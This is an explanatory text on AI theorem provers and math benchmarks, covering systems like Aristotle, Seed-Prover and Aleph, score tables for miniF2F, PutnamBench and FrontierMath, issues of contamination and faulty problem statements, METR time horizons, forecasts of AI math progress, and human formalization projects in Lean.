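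Errors in the plan are common. A badly translated lemma wastes some computing, and a false one stays unproved, but neither can cause a wrong proof to be accepted, because the kernel checks the finished proof against the original theorem. The prose loop that Huang and Yang built for the same contest lacked this protection because it relied on the model itself to judge when a proof was correct.

In Aristotle's Lean search, a single language model with more than 200 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how promising each goal is. Different routes often lead to the same goal, so Aristotle merges duplicates to avoid repeating work. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search tries the hardest part first. Aristotle can also try to prove a goal's negation, which lets it discard false lemmas. This ability was also useful outside contests, when Harmonic ran Aristotle on several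 chapters of a Lean textbook by Terence Tao and it found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples.

If Aristotle fails to solve a problem at first, it retrains its model on its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas. The lemmas come from its failed proof plans, whereas AlphaProof's test-time training relied on variants of the problem. What the model learns from one plan can then help it prove a lemma in another.

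A separate solver modelled on AlphaGeometry works on the geometry problems, because Lean handles diagrams poorly. Its deduction engine, Yuclid, is up to 500 times faster than the first AlphaGeometry's. In about 0.4 seconds, Yuclid solved 17 of the 30 geometry problems described earlier and ran out of deductions on the rest.

For the 2025 IMO, people at Harmonic translated the six problem statements by hand. When a problem asked for an unknown value, a language model with programming tools first proposed candidates. Aristotle then produced machine-checked proofs for Problems 1 to 5.

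Aristotle's work on Problem 4, about an infinite sequence of positive integers, shows how formal checking can catch an error that a human reader could easily miss. One of its prose drafts confused a sequence that always decreases with one that never increases. A sequence of positive integers cannot decrease forever, but it can continue forever without increasing if it settles on a constant value. The argument failed verification in Lean as written, and Aristotle repaired it during translation while keeping the main idea.

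Human solutions to Problem 1, the one about sunny lines, often use the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture but awkward to prove in Lean, so Aristotle used an algebraic argument about permutations instead. For the game in Problem 5, it defined a function that does not appear in the problem, f(k) = k√2/(2k − 1), and used it to track who was winning.

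ByteDance was officially invited to the same contest, with a deadline of 18 July for its proofs. It also relied on people to translate the statements and on a separate geometry program, which solved Problem 2 in two seconds. Seed-Prover had proved Problems 3, 4 and 5 by the deadline and finished Problem 1 afterwards. Harmonic and ByteDance solved the same five problems, although Aristotle builds its proofs step by step and Seed-Prover writes and repairs whole ones. Both systems use prose reasoning to break a problem into lemmas that Lean can check, and this probably mattered more than the choice between steps and whole proofs.

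### Scores and attempt budgets

The next table gives scores on the miniF2F test set, taken from comparisons by Kim and Yun, Ren and colleagues, and ByteDance. "Steps" means search steps per problem, and "proofs" means whole proofs per problem. The two units cannot be converted into each other.

| Date | Prover | Budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | InternLM2-Math-Plus | 3,200 steps | 48.8% |
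| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 32 proofs | 48.0% |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with search | 3,200 steps | 55.0% |
| October 2024 | InternLM2.5-StepProver | 4.9 million steps | 65.9% |
| December 2024 | HunyuanProver | 1.9 million steps | 68.4% |
| February 2025 | BFS-Prover | 2.5 million steps | 70.8% |
| April 2025 | Kimina-Prover Preview | 8,192 proofs | 80.7% |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8,192 proofs | 88.9% |
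| By July 2025 | Kimina-Prover | Not given | 92.2% |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | Medium setting, heavy for the last problem | 99.6% |

The 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 61.9% with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32, 86.6% with 1,024 and 88.9% with 8,192. This slow rise means that the model solves some problems almost every time and has very little chance on others. If it had a 61.9% chance of success on every attempt at every problem, it would have solved practically the whole set within 32 attempts. Increasing the attempts from 1,024 to 8,192 let it solve only about six more problems. Extra attempts can also make up for a smaller model. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 82.0% with 8,192 attempts, almost matching the larger version's score with 32.

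The number of PutnamBench problems differs between results because the set has grown and some teams left out problems that did not work with their version of Lean.

| Date | Prover | Budget | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 10 proofs | 1 of 640 |
| February 2025 | Goedel-Prover | 512 proofs | 7 of 644 |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 proofs | 49 of 658 |
| By July 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | Not given | 86 of 657 |
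| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | Light setting | 201 of 657 |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | Light, then medium | 331 of 657 |
| Before January 2026 | Hilbert | Not given | 462 |
| January 2026 | Aleph | $68 on average | 668 of 672 |
| August 2026 | Aleph | $74 on average | 672 of 672 |

The two Seed-Prover rows show the effect of a larger budget most clearly, because the model and the problems are the same. The light setting is the repair loop described above and takes an hour or two. It solved 31% of the problems. The medium setting adds a separate repair loop for each difficult lemma that the main attempt fails to prove. ByteDance ran it on the remaining 456 problems and solved another 130, bringing the total to 50%. Comparing Seed-Prover's light score with a rival's best score would therefore be misleading.

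Researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, built Hilbert. The company Logical Intelligence built Aleph, the next prover to take the lead, to prove that computer code is correct. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), each PutnamBench problem started with a spending limit of $100. The company raised the limit to $300 and then $1,000 for unsolved problems, and spent up to $500 more on each of the last few. The most expensive proof cost $1,468.74, and the longest took 69 hours. In January, Aleph had still not solved four of the problems, and its most expensive proof had cost $1,012.

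These prices are high compared with DeepSeek V4 Flash's six prose solutions at the 2026 IMO, which cost 12 cents in total. But the 12 cents did not cover marking, and Aleph's average includes many hours spent on a few very hard problems.

### The Putnam contest of December 2025

Students sat the 2025 Putnam on 6 December, after all the provers in the miniF2F table had appeared. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover, in which several AI agents work together, solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days. Each problem is worth ten points, so eight complete solutions would have earned a student 80.

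The fastest proof took 43 minutes and the slowest more than eight and a half hours. Token counts ranged from 249,000 to 21 million, and the proofs averaged nearly 1,000 lines of Lean. Anyone can download the proofs and run SafeVerify to check that all twelve are valid, without relying on the company's word.

Two of the eight problems counted as solved during the Putnam contest, B1 and B5, have listed times of 270 and 354 minutes, longer than the three hours students get for the B problems. Either the times add up work that ran in parallel, or Axiom Math's "end of the competition" came later than the end of the students' session. The result is good evidence that a prover could solve a whole new Putnam paper within days, but weaker evidence about what it could do in the six hours students get.

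### Old problems and remembered solutions

New contests matter because a model's training data may include old problems. Prose solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find, and the best provers now begin with a prose proof, so a model that has memorized a solution only has to translate it into a formal proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues argued that direct contamination of PutnamBench was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of its problems. This was a good argument in 2024, when provers mostly worked in Lean alone.

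The risk is greater for miniF2F. Yousefzadeh and colleagues published complete Lean proofs for the 14 IMO problems in the test set that had none, so that developers could see where their models went wrong. They advised against fine-tuning on these proofs, but many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those developers followed the advice.

Comparing Seed-Prover's results on old and new problems gives a rough check on whether memory inflated the earlier results. ByteDance ran it on 155 past IMO problems, and it proved 85% of Problems 1 and 4, 84% of Problems 2 and 5, and 61% of Problems 3 and 6. At these rates, it should have proved about 3.8 of the five non-geometry problems in 2025. It proved four, one of them late. Memory therefore does not seem to have inflated the earlier results by much, although five problems are too few to rule out a moderate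 effect.

### What a percentage hides

An overall score gives an easy exercise the same weight as an IMO problem. Ren and colleagues list DeepSeek-Prover-V2's successes on the miniF2F test set by source.

| Source | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| MATH exercises | 130 | 128 |
| Custom problems | 34 | 30 |
| AMC (US school contests) | 45 | 35 |
| AIME | 15 | 14 |
| IMO | 20 | 10 |

The prover that scored 88.9% solved 50% of the IMO problems. Problems also rank differently in difficulty for provers than for humans. Some of the hardest miniF2F problems that Seed-Prover solved were AMC questions that are fairly simple in prose but require counting the roots of a polynomial, which is laborious in Lean.

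Combinatorics also remains underrepresented. Seed-Prover solved 30 of the 100 combinatorics problems in CombiBench, using the same medium setting with which it solved half of PutnamBench.

### Faulty statements and supplied answers

Some problems in these sets are stated incorrectly. Yousefzadeh and colleagues examined ten IMO problems reported as solved by an earlier system and found that each either dated from the 1960s or had a simplified or incorrect Lean statement. The Kimina-Prover team later released a corrected miniF2F, and Ren and colleagues fixed three more statements before using it.

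Lean users found errors in PutnamBench within days of its release. In a discussion that includes Rute and Topaz (2024), David Renshaw noticed that one problem listed its conditions as optional parameters. Lean lets the user replace an optional parameter's default value, so the theorem probably did not impose the conditions. Adam Topaz soon found a second case of this error.

Two years later, Aleph found 28 more faulty statements, about 4% of the set. It had both the English and the Lean version of each problem, and it noticed while working on the proofs that these 28 did not match. Logical Intelligence checked the corrections by hand, and the maintainers of PutnamBench accepted all of them. If a fault made a statement false, no prover could have solved it. If it made the statement too easy, earlier provers got a point without proving the intended problem. Before the corrections, small differences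 between the top scores therefore meant little.

Whether the prover is given the answer matters more. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, counted 346 PutnamBench problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench keeps the answers separate so that a prover can be tested with or without them, but 33 of the 35 results on its leaderboard at the time came from tests that supplied the answers.

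Sun and colleagues built a system that had to find the answers itself, and it solved 17 of the 346 problems. The low figure partly reflects a small computing budget. In the IMO runs by Harmonic and ByteDance, a language model proposed the right answers to at most four problems, apparently without much trouble. But supplying the answer would remove much of the difficulty of a problem like the 2025 tiling question, where a natural guess is nearly twice the true value.

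When the answers aren't supplied, the circular solutions that worried Lean users in 2024 also become a problem again. Sun and colleagues block them by listing which symbols an answer may contain. For example, if a problem asks for the smallest possible length of a triangle's side, they accept only an ordinary number.

### After the sets are full

The best provers now solve nearly all the problems in miniF2F and PutnamBench. Since July 2025, miniF2F scores have no longer shown which leading prover is better, and PutnamBench now distinguishes provers only by the cost of solving its problems.

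Newer sets try to avoid this. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard for Vals AI's ProofBench uses 100 problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, which are kept private so that models are unlikely to have trained on them. *lean-eval*, which opened in June 2026, adds new problems as provers improve. According to Lean's page about it, the problems should be hard but usually already solved in prose, and the organisers hoped that provers would be unable to solve most of them at launch. In a comparison of nine existing sets in *Live lean triathlon*, *lean-eval* is the only one that changes over time.

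ByteDance's prover led an early version of the *lean-eval* leaderboard with 45 problems solved. On a later version, Axiom Math's prover leads with 264. The number of problems grew in between, so the two totals alone do not measure improvement. The ranking is also unfair to Aristotle, because the organisers used it to screen new problems and typically dropped any that it solved with a single query.

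### General models and specialised provers

Harmonic and ByteDance had machine-checked proofs of the same five IMO problems that OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved in prose, yet the prose results drew more public attention. One reason is that the prose models worked from the official problem statements, while people had to translate the statements for the Lean systems. The prose models also handled geometry without a separate program, and mathematicians could read their proofs without knowing Lean. Above all, they were general language models, so winning gold suggested progress in many kinds of reasoning, while the success of a prover that only writes Lean is little evidence about AI outside mathematics.

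Harmonic replied that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard for a person as writing one. This objection is strongest in research, where there is no marking scheme and no coordinator who has already solved the problem. Even there, a prover can help only with theorems that somebody has already stated correctly in Lean.

The two approaches have since converged. Specialised provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Aristotle adopted prose planning from general models, and general models have learned to write Lean. In the G-Research test, coding agents that were not built as provers attempted PutnamBench problems with some instructions and access to Lean. The best combination of agent and instructions would have placed third on the leaderboard around December 2025, with 213 problems proved, compared with one by GPT-4o seventeen months earlier.

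## How fast scores rose, and what forecasters had expected

AI systems went from solving one PutnamBench problem to solving all 672 in about two years. Tests that ask a language model only for a final answer have become saturated in much the same way, and because some of them are older, they give a longer record of progress. Several groups also made dated forecasts about mathematical AI, so the results can be compared with what people expected.

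### MATH and the AIME

In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of the school contest problems in MATH. A Google model reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, and a year later a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics reached 69.6%. GPT-4 scored 84.3% in August 2023 when it could write and run code, but forecasters did not count that result. Students sit these contests without calculators, and a short program can often find an answer by trying every possibility. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, solved about 95% of a 500-problem sample of MATH.

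The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) then became a standard test. Each of its 15 questions has a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. OpenAI published these results for the 2024 exams.

| Model | Attempts per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 12% |
| o1 | 1 | 74% |
| o1 | 64, taking the most common answer | 83% |
| o1 | 1,000, ranked by a scoring program | 93% |
| o3 | Not given | 96.7% |

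The AIME went from very hard to nearly solved in the seven months between GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and OpenAI's announcement of o3 that December. Most of the rise came with the switch to a reasoning model, which added 62 percentage points with one attempt per problem. Using 1,000 attempts added another 19. The skill did not carry over to proofs. o1-pro, a stronger version of o1, scored close to zero on the proof-based 2025 USAMO.

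### FrontierMath and the dispute over o3

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced a much harder test called FrontierMath in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code before submitting a short program that outputs the answer, often a whole number or a formula. Each answer scores one point or nothing. Epoch AI notes that models can get credit for some problems by guessing the answer from an informal argument.

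Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2% on FrontierMath, and that o3 scored just over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration. It then came out that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to their solutions. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI.

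Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal it publicly, and got that permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. But Epoch admits that the contract left it free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Such an agreement would not prevent a company from using the problems in other ways, such as to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI had also run the o3 test itself. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% figure.

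In Epoch AI's own tests, o3's best score was about 18.7%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more test-time compute or better supporting software. The two tests also used different selections of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's.

Even the lower figure was about nine times the previous best. Google, which had no access to the solutions, later reached 38% on Epoch's 290 private problems with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's access to solutions can't explain the rise since its first score, though it was a good reason to distrust that score.

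### Tier 4 and its corrected problems

In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. The table gives some of the scores since then.

| Date | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | Original 50 |
| Late 2025 | 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Original 50 |
| May 2026 | 48% | Original 50 |
| June 2026 | 88% (Claude Fable 5) | Corrected 43 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Corrected 43 |

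The September figure comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had answered correctly, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch keeps two of the 43 problems public and normally scores models on the other 41, so 97.6% would mean 40 correct answers.

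The score roughly doubled between May and September 2026, but the test changed in that time. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The final figure was 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above 62% on the original Tier 4 set. Some of the errors may not have had that effect, but *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly the same. Some of the apparent progress in mid-2026 therefore came from fixing errors in the test.

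In November 2025 Epoch also raised the token limit for each problem tenfold, because more and more models were running out of tokens. It reran only some recent, strong models under the new limit.

New reasoning tests are getting harder to write. In a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argues that a new test has to give up at least one of four features of the old ones: they used only text, took little time, were easy to grade, and covered tasks at which human experts were better than AI.

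### Mathematics compared with other kinds of work

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, since 50% on MATH and 50% on Tier 4 reflect very different abilities. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, converts scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this measure to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software.

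The method assumes that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with

chance of success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which METR sets at 1 in 1,000 for the AIME, and β measures how much harder longer tasks are for the model. METR uses a β of about 0.6 when it has only an overall score. With that value and a negligible chance of guessing correctly, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete 65% of 50-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

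The estimates of how long people take to solve the mathematics problems are rough. For MATH, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on a sample of 28 questions and got 24 right. For the AIME, he divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. If the time grows by the same percentage from each question to the next, the first takes about 5 minutes and the last about 24.

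METR then adjusted these times for failure, because a question that most people get wrong is harder than the time they spend on it would indicate. It estimated that a strong contestant, scoring about 10 out of 15, has a 98% chance of answering the first question correctly and a 10% chance on the last. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, it takes ten such contestants on average to get one correct answer to the last question, so the adjustment raises its time from 24 minutes to about four hours. A model's horizon on the AIME depends heavily on this estimate.

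| Kind of work | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AIME-style problems | About 3 months | 16-fold |
| METR's software and research tasks, since 2024 | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| Range across coding, mathematics and science questions | 2 to 6 months | 4- to 64-fold |
| Tesla self-driving | About 20 months | 1.5-fold |

By these figures, AI improved much faster at mathematics than at self-driving, but not clearly faster than at other desk work. A second set of AIME scores gave an even steeper trend than the one in the table, probably because it lacked data for early 2024 models. Differences of a month or so in doubling time therefore mean little. AI also improved at using a computer through its screen or browser at a similar rate to mathematics, although as of March 2025 its time horizons there were about 50 times shorter than those for mathematics. METR's later page, *Task-Completion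 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes similar exponential trends across domains, at different absolute levels.

METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, and that people may create benchmarks mainly where they expect progress soon. Scores in the fast group of METR's comparison may have risen quickly because answers are easy to check, which is Hilton's explanation, or because the work needs no laboratory. The comparison fits either explanation, since the fast group has both advantages and none of the benchmarks covers laboratory work.

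### Forecasts from 2021 to 2025

The next table lists the main forecasts. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are researchers known for their work on the risks of advanced AI. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Paid forecasters | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| August 2021 | Paid forecasters | About 52% on MATH by June 2025 | Passed by June 2023 |
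| November 2021 | Christiano | Under 8% chance of IMO gold in 2022–2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | Over 16% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of IMO gold by then | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Domain experts | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| Around the start of 2025 | Survey of 421 people | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
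| March 2025 | Daniel Litt | 25% chance of a top-level AI paper by 2030 | Still open |

Progress on MATH was much faster than forecasters had predicted in 2021, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, had commissioned the forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They predicted 52% for 2025, which he thought bold at the time. The Google result of 50.3% appeared on the day the first forecast closed, nearly matching the 2025 prediction three years early.

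Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions, which might have made the forecasters look worse than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid a separate group, without this limit, to forecast MATH scores for 2026. That group gave about a 75% chance that AI would score below 50.3% even in 2026.

### How much one bet should change

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. Yudkowsky gave a probability of "at least 16%" that the technical capability for an AI to win IMO gold would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano first gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the next four Olympiads, then said he might go to 8% for gold. In early 2022, Christiano set the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to be built before the contest and be able to win gold within the contest's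 time limits.

Christiano later commented on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he hoped this definition, rather than the looser "end of 2025", would settle both the bet and the market. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment under his post.

Suppose an observer trusted the two men equally beforehand. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

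1/1 × 16/8 = 2/1

The observer should now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of 67% and Christiano's 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 84/92, and the weight on Christiano's view would have risen only to 52%. Christiano expressed these ratios in bits by taking their base-2 logarithms. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

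The calculation compares the two men but does not show that either was right. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so gold carried 3.6 bits for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky. Another commenter on the post had given it 30%, and the same rule gives that commenter nearly twice as much additional weight as Yudkowsky.

There are also reasons to move less than the formula implies. Christiano pointed out that each of them had thought about the question for only a few hours, so the bet was a poor test of their deeper views about AI. The bet also had a second half, on whether an AI would solve the hardest problem, and that turned out in his favor. His rule for identifying the hardest problem usually picked Problem 6, but switched to Problem 3 if that was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. The rule therefore picked Problem 3 in 2024, when AlphaProof solved Problem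 6 but failed on Problem 3. In 2025 it picked Problem 6, a tiling problem that neither gold-level model solved. His forecast of under 4% for the hardest problem held up, but he earns very little credit for correctly expecting such an unlikely event not to happen.

Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds. He would not update on a bronze or silver, so by that standard the silver-level result of 2024 was no reason to change his estimate.

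### The forecasting tournament and the 2025 survey

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put similar questions to a larger group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022 and that 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.3% to the scores that AI reached on MATH, and domain experts 21.4%. For IMO gold, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%.

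Over the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. By the same arithmetic as before, the IMO result alone should multiply the odds in favour of the experts by 3.7, so judging the two groups by that result would have led to the wrong conclusion about their general skill. The experts did, however, also do better on the other AI benchmarks.

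Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. The survey in the second-to-last row of the table asked mostly junior AI professionals, many of whom expected human-level machines by 2030. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, because people who answered before o3 was announced were about 30% too low and those who answered afterward were about 10% too high. Epoch's writer had expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and blames his error on reading too much into o3's sudden jump.

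### Whether a beaten forecast shows acceleration

A result can beat a forecast because progress sped up or because the forecast was poor. The tournament's participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not too pessimistic about technology in general. They underestimated AI on all four benchmarks the institute highlights, but most of these depend on the same language models, so the four misses are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones.

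Forecasters were wrong partly because they had little data. In 2021 nobody had a trend to extrapolate for the IMO, as Christiano noted, and MATH had only just appeared. Forecasters did better once they had seen a year of results. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a forecast of what the MATH score would be a year later, and the actual score of 69.6% was slightly below his median.

Results on MATH also show that scores can beat forecasts without progress speeding up. The best score rose by 43 points in the year it beat the forecasts and by 19 points the next year.

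Percentage scores can also make steady progress look like acceleration. In METR's formula, with β at 0.6 and all tasks the same length, a model whose horizon is 1/32 of that length scores about 5%. Doubling its horizon adds 4 points, while doubling a horizon equal to the task length adds 15. Scores on a test like Tier 4 can therefore stay near zero for a while and then rise quickly, even if the models improve at a constant rate.

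Increased investment is another possible cause. Christiano said in advance that investment in theorem proving had historically been low, so he would not learn much from a gold medal about progress in crowded fields. Companies have since entered the field. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, mentions in Asterisk that Harmonic had raised $75 million. He expected AI to win the IMO "within one to three years" of writing, because software can check proofs during training. If much of the surprise came from a neglected subject attracting investment, the resulting gain in capability would be real but could happen only once, so it would be a poor basis for extrapolating the rate of progress.

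The complaint that tests are easy to train for applies most to MATH and the AIME, where a program can score every attempt during training. It applies less to the IMO, which requires new proofs that people must grade. Even so, the July 2025 IMO result was less informative than it would have been in 2022. Before the contest, Epoch AI warned that some results would generate hype but provide little information, because AlphaProof had already set a high baseline.

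Trends in a single measure over time are better evidence of acceleration. METR found that time horizons on its software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. It found exponential or slightly faster growth in the other domains, with no sign of a slowdown. These findings support some acceleration in AI generally, but not one specific to mathematics.

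### Forecasts about research papers

Forecasts about research are harder to meet by training an AI for a test than forecasts about test scores. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who compared IMO problems with research, made a bet with a colleague. According to New Scientist (2026), he gave only a 25% chance that by 2030 an AI could write a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians. A year later he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet". One well-informed person had changed his mind, but the forecast was still unresolved because no AI had yet met the condition.

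Such forecasts are also harder to score. In January 2026, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By mid-year, after news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, she had decided the prediction was wrong. When she scored it properly, she found the outcome more ambiguous than she had assumed.

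## Turning known research mathematics into checked proofs

Mathematicians also spend months or years formalizing known theorems. This work adds no new theorems, unlike the claimed AI results on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations. It matters to the compression argument because checking proofs is one of the few steps that could still slow down mathematics, which needs no laboratories.

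### Blueprints

Prose proofs leave out steps that readers can supply. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) takes a textbook proof, a few lines long, that √2 is irrational. A formal version also has to show, for instance, that any fraction can be written so that its numerator and denominator are not both even. His Lean version, written with help from Anthropic's Claude, was 140 lines long. He could have used a single line citing Mathlib, which already contains the theorem.

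Research proofs are far longer, so a team begins with a blueprint, a prose document that breaks the proof into small lemmas and records which lemmas depend on which. The dependencies form a graph that leads from facts already in Mathlib to the main theorem. The team then writes Lean definitions for any concepts that Mathlib lacks and states each lemma in Lean, leaving the proof blank. Anyone can then prove a lemma without knowing the rest of the argument, and the kernel checks the proof so the organisers don't have to. Kontorovich (2024), in *Outstanding Tasks V6*, asked volunteers on one project to claim a task before starting, so that no two people would prove the same lemma.

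### Two human projects

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, asked Lean users to check a theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. A new approach to analysis depended on the theorem, and he was not completely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin led more than a dozen people in the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They checked the hardest part in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. Much of the remaining work went into background theory that Mathlib lacked.

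The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project was much faster. In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers or vectors that produce unusually few different sums. Tao organised the formalization, and about two dozen people finished it in around three weeks. The proof was short and used fairly elementary tools, many already in Mathlib.

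People did the work in both cases, but Liquid Tensor took about 27 times as long as Freiman–Ruzsa. The time a formalization takes depends heavily on the theorem and on how much groundwork already exists.

Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that the largest human formalization projects devoted to a single goal rarely exceed about 500,000 lines of code and can take a decade or longer. It puts Mathlib, to which more than 600 people have contributed since 2017, at about 2 million lines.

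### Twenty-two million implications

In September 2024 Tao started the Equational Theories Project to settle millions of small problems instead of proving one large theorem. The project concerns operations that combine two elements of a set into one, written x ∗ y, and the laws they may satisfy. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, participants sought to determine whether every operation that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, possible implications.

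Some implications between algebraic laws are easy to prove or refute. The law x ∗ y = z ∗ w means that all products are equal, so it implies the commutative law, x ∗ y = y ∗ x. The commutative law does not imply the associative law, (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z). One counterexample is the operation on {0, 1} where x ∗ y is 0 when x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. It is commutative, but (0 ∗ 0) ∗ 1 = 1 ∗ 1 = 0, while 0 ∗ (0 ∗ 1) = 0 ∗ 1 = 1.

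One result often settles many others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. An operation that satisfies 100 of the laws and violates the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications at once. Volunteers used computers to search small operation tables and ran automated theorem provers, which search for proofs using fixed logical rules and contain no language model. Within about three weeks, fewer than a thousand implications (under 0.005% of the total) remained open.

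The last few implications took another six months. Most needed unusual counterexamples, often infinite ones, and people had to invent ways to construct them. One method builds an infinite operation table entry by entry, so that each new entry respects one law while the table as a whole breaks another. By April 2025 the project had proved or refuted every implication in Lean, although one was still open for finite sets. People also chose the question, coordinated the contributors and wrote the software that combined the results. Language models played only a small part.

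### The human project on the prime number theorem

The prime number theorem describes how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. The number of primes up to x is close to Li(x), an integral that is roughly x / log x. The theorem has several forms, which differ in how tightly they bound the error in this estimate.

| Form | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Weak | Becomes negligible compared with x / log x |
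| Medium | A constant times x × exp(−c (log x)^(1/10)) |
| Strong | A constant times x × exp(−c (log x)^(1/2)) |

Here c is a positive constant. If c were 1 and x were 10^100, the exponential factor would be about 0.18 in the medium form and about one four-millionth in the strong form.

In January 2024, according to *Gauss* (Lichtman and Han, 2025), Tao and Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, set the challenge of proving the theorem in Lean. The project's blueprint, *Prime Number Theorem And*, lists four earlier proofs in other proof assistants, the first from 2005. Kontorovich and Tao wanted methods that would extend to more general theorems, including one that the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was expected to need.

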